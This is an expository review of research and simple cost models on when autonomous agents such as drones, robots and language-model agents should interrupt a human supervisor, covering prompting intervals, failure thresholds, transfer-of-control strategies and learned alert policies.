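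The results also don't show that sending unnecessary requests would help. Busier participants did better at finding and destroying targets, but their vehicles tracked known targets less well. Hart attributes the worse tracking to extra intervention in a job that the software did best when left alone.

### The net value of a request

A request is worth sending if the improvement it is expected to bring exceeds everything it costs:

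net value = expected improvement − cost of the person's time − cost of the added waiting.

Each question takes the person time to answer and time to switch tasks. It also adds waiting, both for the agent that asks and for every other agent in the queue that it delays. At 24 questions an hour, the average question takes ten minutes from arrival to answer, but one more question an hour adds a full hour of waiting across all the agents.

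To see where asking stops being worthwhile, measure everything in minutes of agent work and ignore switching. Suppose that the agents send their most useful questions first. The first question each hour is expected to save 39 minutes of work, the second 38, and so on. An answer takes two minutes of the officer's time, and each minute that a question goes unanswered costs one minute of agent work. With the same random arrivals and answer times as before, the results are:

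| Question added each hour | Expected improvement | Officer's time | Added waiting | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4th | 36 | 2 | 2.6 | 31.4 |
| 12th | 28 | 2 | 5.3 | 20.7 |
| 20th | 20 | 2 | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 21st | 19 | 2 | 20.0 | −3.0 |
| 24th | 16 | 2 | 42.9 | −28.9 |

The agents should therefore stop at 20 questions an hour, which keeps the officer busy 67% of the time. The 24th question would still save 16 minutes of work and take two minutes of the officer's time. An agent that counted only its own ten-minute delay would send it, although the delay to other agents would leave the team worse off.

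The answer happens to be near 70% because of the numbers used here. If the agents can fill half their waiting time with other useful work, the 22nd question is still worth asking, and the officer's utilisation can rise to 73%. If a minute of the officer's time is worth ten minutes of an agent's, the agents should stop after the 13th question, when utilisation is 43%.

The example assumes that the quality of the answers stays constant. If the officer makes more mistakes when busy, each additional question also reduces the value of the others, as the five easy objects did on the radar screen. Answers can also overlap. Once the officer has entered the clinic's deadline, a second drone that asks about it will get no new information.

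But a later answer is not always worth less than an earlier one. In the flood example, moving the school from drone B to drone C would make the original plan worse, but it adds two points after the officer enters the clinic's deadline. A system that judged each request separately would initially reject the school move and have to reconsider it once the deadline had changed the plan.

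## How often to ask

Once a person is busy, each extra request is worth less than the last, so every team has a best frequency of asking. Few designers have the numbers needed to calculate it. Researchers at MIT instead tested a few prompting intervals in OPS-USERS, the simulated-vehicle system described above, and measured the effects on the operators and the missions.

### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

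Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, compared software that prompted the operator to replan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The system and intervals match those of the missions in which nine cooperative operators out of 31 did better than an obedient one. This paper and the one on those missions probably draw on the same participants, so they should count as one experiment.

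The planner could produce new plans every few seconds, and the interval limited only how often it notified the operator about them. Between prompts, the vehicles could swap tasks among themselves. "Replanning" meant opening the screen that compares the current plan with the new one, whether or not the operator accepted the new plan.

Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and lowered the performance of the whole system. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) also reports that operators were busy for a larger share of the time when the fixed replanning interval was shorter. If comparing two plans takes 15 seconds, for example, doing so every 30 seconds would take up half of the operator's time, compared with a third if the interval is 45 seconds and an eighth if it is 120. The operator also has to identify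 targets, answer messages and approve weapons.

But operators could open the comparison screen and replan whenever they liked, regardless of the prompting interval. At the longest interval, 120 seconds, they generally could not wait for the next prompt. At least a third ignored the prompts. Cummings and colleagues put much of the blame on operators who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans of their own, which raised their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. A longer interval would not have stopped these operators from replanning so often.

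*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that operators who followed the prompts, called "consenters", had a lower workload and better results. Operators chose whether to follow the prompts, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of cooperating from the effect of whatever made them cooperate. People with video game experience tended to collaborate more, and they may already have been better at a task that resembles a video game. Operators with negative attitudes towards drones tended to perform poorly.

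Some participants also had reasons to ignore the prompts. About 35% were frustrated with the planner, and one complained that it "does its own thing most of the time". A longer interval reduces the number of unwanted proposals for someone who thinks the plans have the wrong goals, but it doesn't improve the plans.

Another experiment with the same system found that more frequent prompts raised operators' workload but did not worsen performance. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013), 31 operators each flew two ten-minute missions, one with prompts every 30 seconds and one with prompts every 45. Both missions were more demanding than those in another experiment with the system, with twice as many targets, much faster vehicles and 71% more text messages. Average utilisation stayed above 70% for almost the whole mission with 30-second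 prompts, but rose above 70% only briefly at the start with 45-second prompts.

The two settings produced no significant difference in performance, which Clare measured mainly by the area the vehicles searched. Clare takes this as support for the idea that interventions become less effective when the operator is overloaded, because the busier operators stepped in more often without performing significantly better. Another, simpler explanation is that a plan that is 45 seconds old may be barely worse than one that is 30 seconds old, so the extra reviews had little to improve.

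### Letting the operator set the interval

If people differ in how often they want to replan, they could choose the interval between prompts themselves. Clare and colleagues added an on-screen dial that let operators set the interval anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. All 29 participants had previously used the system without the dial. Each flew three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

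Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions (62%). Two people never used it, and the published counts imply that nine used it in one mission, nine in two and nine in all three. Those who adjusted it did so 2.4 times per mission on average. Of the nine who used it in only one mission, seven did so when it started at 120 seconds, which again suggests that people found two minutes too long.

The settings still stayed close to their starting values. The median operator's average interval over a whole mission was 30 seconds when it started at 30, 45 when it started at 45, and 93 when it started at 120. Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, in which the initial value influences what the operator thinks is a normal interval. The operators' final settings suggest that much of the effect has a simpler cause.

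| Final settings | 30-second start | 45-second start | 120-second start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operators who never moved the dial, out of 29 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Median final interval | 30 s | 45 s | 68.5 s |
| Mean final interval | 71 s | 81 s | 94 s |
| Mean for those who moved the dial, worked out from the rows above | 105 s | 112 s | 83 s |

All the averages leave out the one or two operators in each group who ended with prompts off. The last row is calculated from the others by removing the operators who stayed at the starting value. Those who moved the dial did not end up near that value, and finished at an average of roughly one and a half to two minutes wherever they had started. The order of the three figures means little, because individual settings varied widely and different people moved the dial each time. The default seems to have had its effect mostly through the operators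 who left it alone, whether because they were content, too busy or had forgotten about the dial.

This may also explain an apparent contradiction. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, a conference abstract by Maere, Clare and Cummings that seems to concern the same experiment, reports that operators favoured particular intervals no matter where they started. That is roughly true of the people who turned the dial, and it is also true of how often people replanned. The average time between actual replans did not differ significantly between the three starting values, but the spread was twice as wide after a 120-second start as after a 30-second start. With a short default, nearly everyone replanned rapidly, while with a long one some people replanned rapidly and others infrequently.

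Clare and colleagues found large differences in performance depending on where the dial started. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when it started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds. The area they searched did not differ significantly.

Workload had risen with shorter intervals in the fixed-interval experiment, but here it did not differ. Operators were about equally busy whichever interval they started with, and they rated their workload at 2.8, 2.7 and 2.8 out of 5. Clare and colleagues attribute this to the dial, which let people adjust their workload to suit themselves. The evidence is indirect because the experiment had no group without a dial, so the comparison is with earlier missions that lasted ten minutes instead of fifteen and with operators who had less practice. Workloads would also be equal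 if people replanned when they wanted to, regardless of the prompts. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that the dial did not improve performance overall.

### Whether the starting interval caused the difference

It is tempting to conclude that designers should start the dial at 45 seconds. For that to follow, the starting value must have changed something that the operators did or experienced, and that change must have affected the mission. The results for each step look like this:

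| Relationship tested | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Starting interval and average interval set on the dial | Strong difference (*p* < 0.001) |
| Average interval set and actual time between replans | Modest correlation (0.33) |
| Starting interval and actual time between replans | No significant difference (*p* = 0.47) |
| Starting interval and utilisation | No significant difference (*p* = 0.32) |
| Average interval set and any performance measure | No significant correlation |
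| Starting interval and targets found, tracked or destroyed | Strong differences (*p* < 0.001 for each) |

The starting interval predicts performance, but the intermediate effects that would usually explain this are missing. Operators who began at 30 seconds did not replan more often on average and were not busier. Operators who had longer intervals during the mission did not do better than those who had shorter ones. The correlation between the set and actual intervals was 0.33, which leaves about nine tenths of the variation unexplained, although Clare and colleagues describe the two as closely aligned.

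The sizes of the differences are also odd, because the starting value predicts the number of hostile targets destroyed better than it predicts the dial setting. If it affected the mission only through the dial setting, the reverse should be true. The researchers used a test that ranks all the missions by score and compares the ranks of the three groups. Dividing the test statistic by the number of missions minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. This share is 31% for hostile targets destroyed, about 21% each for targets found and tracking time, and 20% for the average interval set on the dial.

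The alerts themselves may have done the harm. Each came with a sound, and an operator who left the dial at 30 seconds heard up to 30 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 7 at 120 seconds. An operator who hears an alert and ignores it may still lose track of a search, without being counted as busy or replanning. Most of the harm might also occur in the first minutes, before the operator adjusts the dial. But operators who set longer intervals did not score noticeably better, as they should have if the alerts were so disruptive. Differences in skill between operators could have hidden a small benefit, but are unlikely to have hidden a large one.

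Differences between the scenarios could also explain the result. Each operator flew three scenarios, which Clare and colleagues describe as "different, but similar in difficulty". They varied the order in which people met the three starting intervals, so practice should not have favoured any of them. But they do not report pairing each starting interval with each scenario equally often, and in places they write as if each interval had its own scenario, as in "the 120 second interval scenario".

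If every operator met the 30-second start in the same scenario, and its targets happened to be harder to find, scores would be lowest after that start even if the dial had no effect. They would also have no particular relation to the chosen interval, replanning or workload, and the table shows this same pattern. This doesn't prove that the researchers paired the scenarios this way, and "scenario" may just have been their word for a mission, but the published account doesn't rule it out. A small difference in difficulty explains these results more naturally than a starting value that affects scores without changing average behaviour.

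The earlier finding that performance was worse under rapid replanning is evidence that rapid replanning was the cause only if that experiment paired intervals and scenarios differently. The test with 31 operators and only two intervals found no difference in performance, but it mainly measured the area searched, and the starting interval made no difference to that either. This test therefore can't show whether short intervals reduce the number of targets found.

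Designers can conclude from the dial experiment that many people will keep whatever interval they are given, since 28% to 45% of the operators in each group did. The experiment provides much weaker evidence that 45 seconds is better than 30 or 120. A better test would pair every starting interval with every scenario and include a group whose interval cannot be changed.

Even a cleaner experiment might not identify a single best setting. Maere and colleagues report that more replanning was associated with more targets destroyed but poorer tracking of targets. Hart found the same trade-off in the long, quiet missions. An operator who wants to find and destroy targets quickly may therefore do well to replan more often than one who has to keep known targets in view.

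### Asking when a better plan is available

A timer prompts the operator even when nothing important has changed. The alternative is to prompt only when a new plan is better than the current one by a minimum amount. In one experiment that Clare analysed in 2013, a button flashed whenever a new plan's predicted score was at least 5% higher. Thirty operators each flew two 20-minute missions with no fixed prompting interval, and they could still replan at any time.

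Clare sorted the 60 missions by the area searched and compared the 11 best with the 26 worst. Operators in the best missions replanned more often, which seems to contradict the finding that rapid replanning hurts performance. But they also spent less time on each comparison and created more search tasks. Their utilisation did not differ significantly from that of operators in the worst missions.

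Some of the extra replanning comes from the extra search tasks, because each task must be in an approved plan before it can be carried out. An operator with many ideas about where to search therefore has to replan often, which is different from opening the screen every few seconds hoping for a better plan.

The operators also had time to spare. Their average utilisation fell from about 60% at the start to 30% at the end, far below the level in the mission with 30-second prompts. A quick review takes little time from other work when the person would otherwise be waiting. However, these comparisons are between people who chose different strategies. When Clare ranked the missions by targets found instead of area searched, the behaviour of the best and worst operators did not differ significantly.

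The experiment did not compare the 5% rule with a timer, so it cannot show which works better. The rule's weakness is that the planner calculates the improvement using its own scoring. In the flood example, the planner has no record of the clinic's deadline, so it would find no better plan and never prompt the duty officer to look at the clinic. A timer might happen to catch the problem, since any review gives the officer a chance to notice it.

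If the threshold is very low, the button flashes for trivial gains, and if it is high, several small improvements may pass without a prompt. The same percentage gain may also be worth reviewing at one moment and not at another. A 5% gain on a plan worth 40 points is two points, whether reviewing it takes the operator five seconds or a minute.

### Asking after repeated failures

Language-model agents can use their own failures to decide when to ask a human for help. Wang, He and Lu (2026) tested this in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* with a single agent playing Minecraft. Their system, AHCE, lets the agent try to correct itself before it calls a human expert. With only one agent, the experiment could not test task allocation, but it varied how readily the agent asked for help and measured human effort and success rate.

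The agent divides its job into subtasks, such as finding wood. A subtask fails when the agent exceeds a maximum number of steps. The agent asks the expert when the number of consecutive failures exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of one, it asks after its second failure in a row, and with a threshold of three, after its fourth. With an infinite threshold, it never asks.

Wang and colleagues varied the threshold on two tasks. On the harder one, making a stone pickaxe, raising the threshold from one to three cut the human share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%, but the success rate fell sharply above three. Making a wooden sword takes fewer steps, and the agent succeeded every time until the threshold went above five. The agent could therefore safely try for longer on the sword than on the pickaxe.

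A likely reason is that a long task has more points where the agent can fail and not recover. An agent that doesn't know it has to dig down for stone can search the surface indefinitely, and retrying doesn't help. On the pickaxe task, the total time also became much less predictable at higher thresholds, because the agent sometimes succeeded by luck and sometimes stayed stuck in a long loop.

The drop from 30% to 10% overstates how much work the expert saved. The percentage is human time divided by total time, and an agent that tries longer before asking can take longer overall. If an expert spends 60 seconds on a task that takes 200 seconds, the share is 30%. If the agent then spends another 400 seconds on failed attempts, the share drops to 10% even though the expert still spends 60 seconds. In the experiment, human time did fall as the threshold rose, but it levelled off at about 50 to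 60 seconds on the pickaxe because the agent needed some help from the expert however long it tried.

Wang and colleagues chose a threshold of three for their main tests based on these two tasks. Three is a sensible compromise between them, but there is no reason to expect it to suit other work. What "three failures" means also depends on the step limit. If a designer doubles the steps allowed for each subtask, an agent with the same threshold may try for twice as long before it asks.

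In a team, an agent that keeps retrying can also delay other agents. An agent stuck on an isolated part of the damage report can make several more attempts with little effect on the rest of the team. But if the agent that collects inspection records is stuck, the agent that writes the report has to wait through every failed attempt. A fault that affects several agents at once, such as a broken database, can also make them all reach the threshold for asking at the same time, so the person gets a burst of questions.

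Agents that ask for help only after a failure will miss errors they cannot detect. In the flood example, drone A reaches the clinic at minute six and completes its inspection as planned, but the visit is useless. The drone never asks the officer because no subtask has failed. A timer or an approval step before take-off would give the officer at least one chance to catch the mistake.

These weaknesses suggest using more than one trigger. Agents could ask when they are stuck or when the planner predicts a substantial gain, and the person could also review the whole plan periodically in case both triggers miss a problem. These reviews can be far apart because the other triggers handle the problems that the software can detect. None of these experiments tested such a combination. Designers can also replace the fixed thresholds with software that learns when to alert the person.

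### Why an interval in seconds does not carry over

Suppose the flood mission lasts all day and residents keep reporting new sites. The allocation slowly goes out of date. After *t* minutes without a review, the drones earn *a* × *t* fewer points per minute than they would with a fresh plan. If the officer reviews the plan every *T* minutes, the average loss is *aT*/2 points per minute. Each review costs the equivalent of *c* points in the officer's time and any waiting, which adds *c*/*T* per minute:

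total cost per minute = *aT*/2 + *c*/*T*.

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*a*). If *a* is 1 and *c* is 2, the officer should review the plan every two minutes.

| Time between reviews | Loss from an outdated plan, per minute | Cost of reviews, per minute | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 1 minute | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 minutes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
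| 8 minutes | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |

For the language-model agents writing the damage report, the best interval is 20 minutes if their plan goes out of date a hundred times more slowly and a review takes the same effort. If reading their plan also takes four times as much effort, the best interval is 40 minutes. Prompting their supervisor every 45 seconds, as worked for simulated drones, would be far too often.

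The designer does not need exact numbers, since an interval half or twice as long as the best one increases the loss by only 25%. An interval a quarter or four times as long more than doubles it. The small effect of changes near the best interval might also help explain why going from 30 to 45 seconds can affect workload without visibly affecting performance.

The formula assumes that plans go out of date steadily. If important changes are rare and sudden, most scheduled reviews are unnecessary, and a reliable trigger would do better. For example, if such changes occur at random, once every 20 minutes on average, and a person reviews the plan every two minutes, about nine out of ten reviews will be unnecessary. The formula also treats the burden of a review as constant, although it rises when the person is busy and other requests have to wait.

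To set an interval for a particular team, a designer would therefore need to measure how quickly the approved plan loses value. The planner can measure part of this loss by recording, every few seconds, how much better its newest plan is than the approved one. This misses any loss that depends on information the planner lacks. To estimate that part, the designer can have people review some plans in trial runs, note which ones they change and measure how much the changes improve the result.

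The time a review takes includes reading the plans, deciding, and getting back into the interrupted work, and it depends heavily on how the software presents the question. In the Minecraft tests, experts spent an average of 310 seconds per hard task when they received the agent's raw log, but only 79 seconds when they received specific questions from the larger of two trained models. Wang and colleagues used the same failure threshold in both cases. Clearer questions can make it worthwhile to ask more often.

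The designer also has to know how busy the person is with other duties and whether the agents keep working while they wait for an answer. In OPS-USERS, the vehicles continued with the old plan, so when a review was late, the team lost only the new plan's advantage over the old one during the delay. Agents that stop until the person answers lose all the work they would have done in the meantime.

Finally, a trial should log prompts and actual reviews separately. If people ignore half the prompts or open the plan between them, the prompt interval is a poor measure of how often they review the plan. Finding out why people ignore prompts may then help more than changing the interval.

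## When a single agent should stop and ask

An agent with a failure threshold asks for help after the same number of failures whether the person will reply in a minute or a day, and whether or not it has other work to do. A better rule would have the agent compare asking with deciding alone, searching for the answer, or doing other work in the meantime.

### Handing over a decision and taking it back

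Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe what went wrong when their system, Electric Elves, made this comparison badly. The system gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant called Friday. The assistants worked as a team to reschedule meetings, find speakers and order lunch.

In the first version, the Friday agent learned from its user's past answers which decisions to leave to the user. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. One user's Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the user had not replied in time. Another user's agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

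Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a planned sequence of two kinds of action: handing the decision to someone, with or without a time limit, and gaining time by changing the agent's arrangements with the rest of the team. For example, Friday might ask its user whether they will make it to a meeting, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, and finally decide for itself. Postponing annoys the other participants, but less than leaving them to wait without news.

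For the simplest such strategy, in which the agent asks and takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected utility is

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) × (*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)) d*t* + *R* × (*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)).

Here *Q*ₕ is the value of the person's decision, *Q*ₐ is the value of the agent's, and *W*(*t*) is what the team has lost by waiting until time *t*. *P*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, and *R* is the probability that no answer arrives before *T*. The first part covers cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide.

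The group used auctions to choose who would present at its research meetings. Each Friday agent bid for its user, stating whether the user was able and willing to present, and bids could come in over several days. The auctioneer agent could pick the presenter itself or leave the choice to the team leader, who might have a reason to prefer someone. But the longer the choice took, the less time the presenter had to prepare.

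Suppose the auction opens four days before the meeting. The leader's choice is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 6. The leader takes two days to reply on average, and the chance of a reply in the next hour stays the same however long the agent has waited. Waiting *t* days subtracts *t*²/3 points because it leaves less time to prepare, so the fourth day of delay loses far more points than the first.

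| Agent decides after | Chance that the leader answers first | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 days | 0% | 6.00 |
| 1 day | 39% | 7.33 |
| 2 days | 63% | 7.82 |
| 3 days | 78% | 7.93 |
| 4 days | 86% | 7.87 |

The agent should give the leader three days to answer, then take the decision back and close the auction. The leader answers at a rate of 0.5 per day and would improve the decision by four points, so waiting gains two points a day on average. On day three, delay starts to lose more than that. Waiting also leaves time for late bids, which can improve the agent's own choice.

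If the penalty for waiting rose by a steady one point a day, the agent would have no reason to take the decision back until the meeting forced a choice. At three points a day, it should not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. When the chance of an answer stays constant and the penalty does not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit is therefore useful mainly when each day of delay adds a larger penalty than the last, or when a person who has not answered becomes less likely to answer as time passes.

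In the group's seven auctions, the agent chose the presenter five times. People made the other two choices because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. Scerri and colleagues first used a planner that computed the best action for every situation, but replaced it with three lines of code that waited for the leader and then decided, because the costs and response times hardly varied between auctions. On the logs of three auctions, the planner closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining, and the simpler code with 26%, 20% and 23%.

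No single strategy suited every meeting. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks but about an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting, the model gave an expected utility of 14.8 if the agent, Friday, decided alone. Asking first raised this to 41.9 when the user was in the office and 31.4 when the user was away from the department. For a large meeting where the user had only a passive part, asking an absent user first scored 14.6, the same as deciding alone. Asking and then waiting indefinitely had a large negative value in every case.

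Postponing a decision helps most when the user has a moderate chance of answering promptly. The extra time is probably wasted on a user who is very unlikely to reply, and unnecessary for one who replies quickly. Friday also asked most often when rescheduling would be moderately disruptive, because the right choice is least clear then and the user's opinion is most useful. If rescheduling causes little disruption, postponing by mistake does little harm, and if it causes a lot, Friday can safely decide against it.

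Over seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, and the new version never repeated the serious errors of the old one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the users included the researchers themselves and nobody ran both versions on the same meetings. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

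### Searching while a question is pending

Unlike Friday, which could always fall back on its own judgement, the language-model agents in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, by Wang and colleagues, never guess. An agent that lacks a piece of information must find it or get it from the person before it can finish.

Suppose the agent estimating repair costs for the county's damage report does not know whether the county wants sales tax included. Last year's correspondence may contain the answer. In each period, the agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that does not depend on the answer. It can also send a question, which stays open until the duty officer answers it or the agent withdraws it.

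Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and let *α* be the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ].

The denominator is the probability that the first *k* searches all fail, either because the answer is not in the records or because the agent keeps missing it. The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, the first *k* searches miss it, and the next one finds it. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer is not in the records, so *q* falls as *k* rises.

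Now suppose the agent has finished its other work and sent its question, but the officer is away. Another search is worthwhile if

*q*(*k*) × (*h* + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

A search costs *c*. If it succeeds, it saves the cost of the officer's answer, *h*, and the cost of waiting for it. The officer is available in a fraction *a* of periods, so the expected wait is 1/*a* periods, each of which costs *w*.

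In Wang and colleagues' example, the records contain the answer with probability 0.6, and if they do, a search finds it half the time. An answer from the officer carries a penalty of 1, as does each period of delay, and the officer is available in half the periods. A successful search therefore avoids an expected penalty of 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, while a search carries a penalty of 0.1.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next search succeeds | Expected saving from another search |
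| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 7.9% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.07 |

An agent that has already asked the officer should keep searching until five searches have failed, because the burden of a sixth would outweigh what it saves. When to ask depends on the burden of notifying the officer, which the agent can still avoid until it sends the question.

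If a notification costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. It should ask after one failed search if the cost is 3, after three if it is 8, and only after six if it is 60. Six is one more search than the agent would make if it were already waiting for an answer, because a search that succeeds before it asks also avoids the notification cost.

The "three failures" in the Minecraft experiment were a compromise between two tasks. In this model, the right number of failures before asking follows from the costs and probabilities and can be zero, but someone has to estimate those quantities. The model also assumes that the agent always recognises the right answer when it finds it. In practice, it might mistake an outdated instruction in last year's correspondence for the right answer.

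### Why other work can be a reason to ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can have more need to ask when it has plenty of other work, even though it can keep busy while it looks for the answer. In their example, one search is enough to establish whether the records contain the answer. Notifying the person, getting an answer and waiting one period each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available in half the periods.

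Suppose there is an even chance that the records contain the answer. The agent can search first and ask only if the search fails, or it can ask at once and search if the person turns out to be away. The model gives these expected costs:

| First move | No other work left | One period of other work left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, then ask if the search fails | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Ask, then search if the person is away | 3.30 | 3.55 |

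An agent should search first if it has nothing else to do, but ask first if it has one period of other work left. That work adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first because the agent still needs another period to do it if the search succeeds, which happens half the time. If the search fails, the agent can do the work while it waits for the person.

If the agent asks first, the extra work adds only 0.25 periods on average. If the person is available, the answer arrives while the agent is working, so no time is lost. The agent needs an additional period only if the person is away and the search succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time.

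This reversal occurs when the probability that the records contain the answer is between 0.42 and 0.525. Whether or not the agent has other work, it should ask first below that range and search first above it. The range is narrow because the example allows only one search and one period of work. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

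In the county's case, an agent with half its estimates still to calculate should probably ask about sales tax now. If it finishes the calculations first, it may have nothing to do while the officer is out of the room.

### Questions that the agent can withdraw

Asking first works well in this example partly because the agent can go on searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In some systems, an agent that has asked must leave the matter with the person. Asking first would then cost 4.00 and searching first 3.60, so the agent with one period of work left should search first.

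Allowing withdrawal lowers the best possible cost to 3.55 but gives the person more work. The agent now always sends a question, instead of half the time, and the probability that the person has to answer one rises from 50% to 75%. The extra notifications add 0.50 to the cost and the extra answers add 0.25. But finishing the task sooner reduces the cost by 0.75, and making fewer searches reduces it by 0.05.

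Wang and colleagues argue that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use a person's attention. In their wider tests with repeated searches, the option to withdraw lowered the total cost in every setting but increased the number of human answers in 19% to 40% of settings. In those settings, a designer who counted only questions would conclude that withdrawal had made the system worse.

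The gain in the example is only about 1.4% of the total cost, though, and it depends on the cost assigned to the person's attention. If a notification costs more than 1.1 instead of 1, or an answer costs more than 1.2, searching first has the lower total cost again. The model has no separate cost for returning to interrupted work, so a designer would have to add it to one of these two figures, which could easily make searching first the better choice. When several agents share the person, each question can also delay the others.

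Combining the two approaches might also work well for the county's agent, although neither paper tested this. The agent could send the question, search while it waits, and use its best guess if it has no answer shortly before the report is due. Wang and colleagues mention acting on a guess as a possible extension of their model. The agent would then have to weigh the drawbacks of waiting against the risk of redoing the estimates.

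### Learning when to send an alert

Both models need probabilities that designers often don't have. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang and colleagues instead trained a robot's software on records of 134 simulated runs in tunnels, in which people or models of people sometimes helped the robot by placing a waypoint.

The software learns to predict how much progress the robot will make on its own from the parts of the records where the robot was not following a person's waypoint. It learns to predict how much an intervention would help from how much new ground the robot covered after people stepped in. The inputs include the robot's speed, its recent progress, the obstacles around it and the time since the last alert.

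These predictions affect the decision to send an alert only indirectly, by helping the software represent the situation usefully. The software uses that representation to estimate the long-run reward of sending an alert and of carrying on, then chooses the option with the higher estimate. The training rewards the robot for covering new ground and penalises it for standing still or retracing its steps.

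The software gains between 6 and 11 points for an alert if a person helps and the robot then covers new ground, and loses one point if the person helps but the robot still covers no new ground. If nobody responds, it loses one point when the robot recovers by itself and gains one when the robot stays stuck. The reward includes no penalty for taking the operator's time, and the inputs do not show how busy the operator is, so the software learns when help is useful to the robot but not when it is convenient for the operator.

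Jiang and colleagues tested the result with 20 people, most of them novices. Each supervised one four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor course in three ten-minute sessions, one for each type of alert, in random order. Throughout, they also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected. They could place a waypoint at any time, with or without an alert.

In one session, the robot used the learned alerts. In another, it followed fixed rules and sent an alert if it had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or had covered no new ground in ten seconds. In the third, it sent no alerts, so the participants had to notice problems themselves.

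| Average per session | Learned alerts | Threshold alerts | No alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area explored | 678 m² | 596 m² | 569 m² |
| Number of alerts | 10.7 | 17.0 | none |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | 63% | 47% | n/a |
| Time to recover after an alert | 11.0 s | 14.0 s | n/a |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 39.5 | 43.8 | 51.5 |

The robot explored 14% more ground with learned alerts than with threshold alerts, and 19% more than with no alerts. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in recovery time was not. Participants did not rate the learned alerts as significantly more useful than the threshold alerts, and their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

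Multiplying the averages gives about eight successful alerts per session with the fixed rules and about seven with the learned policy. Unsuccessful alerts fell from about nine to four. The learned policy therefore improved exploration without producing more successful alerts. Its alerts may have come when help mattered more, or the operators may have made better use of the time they saved on unsuccessful alerts. It is impossible to tell which from the published averages.

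Workload was highest when participants received no alerts, because they had to keep watching the robot in case something went wrong while also checking pictures. Several said that alerts spared them constant monitoring and reminded them to return to the robot. Nearly two thirds of the total drop in workload, from 51.5 to 43.8, came with the simple threshold alerts, even though they interrupted people 17 times in ten minutes.

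This seems to contradict the OPS-USERS experiments, in which more frequent prompts raised the operators' workload. But those prompts added work by asking people to compare two schedules whether or not anything was wrong. An alert that a robot is stuck can replace the job of looking for stuck robots. The effect of requests on workload therefore depends on how much monitoring they replace, and people can stop monitoring only if they expect the alerts to catch most problems.

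Much of the benefit may be achievable without learning. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues tested a simpler rule that applies fixed cut-offs to the two predictions. With simulated experts, the robot explored 199 square metres under the fixed thresholds, 219 under the simpler rule and 232 under the full policy. The simpler rule therefore achieved about 60% of the full policy's improvement over the fixed thresholds, and almost as large a share with simulated novices. However, it still needs software that can make the two predictions, and the researchers did not test it with real people.

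The simulated users answered every alert at once, which real people don't. Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation, with and without an intervention, to check that human help caused the progress that followed it. The robot covered 7.7 square metres more with help. The study used only one robot, so an alert never had to wait behind another robot's, and the results can't show how well the policy would work in a team.

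### Waiting for a swarm to settle

In all these cases, an early answer is at least as good for the agents as a late one. This is not always true of a swarm, a large group of simple robots that each adjust to their neighbours. The swarm needs time to settle after an instruction, and a second instruction during that time can make things worse.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) named this effect neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. It is a reason not to give the next instruction too early. The more familiar idea of neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance drops, sets the latest time to give that instruction.

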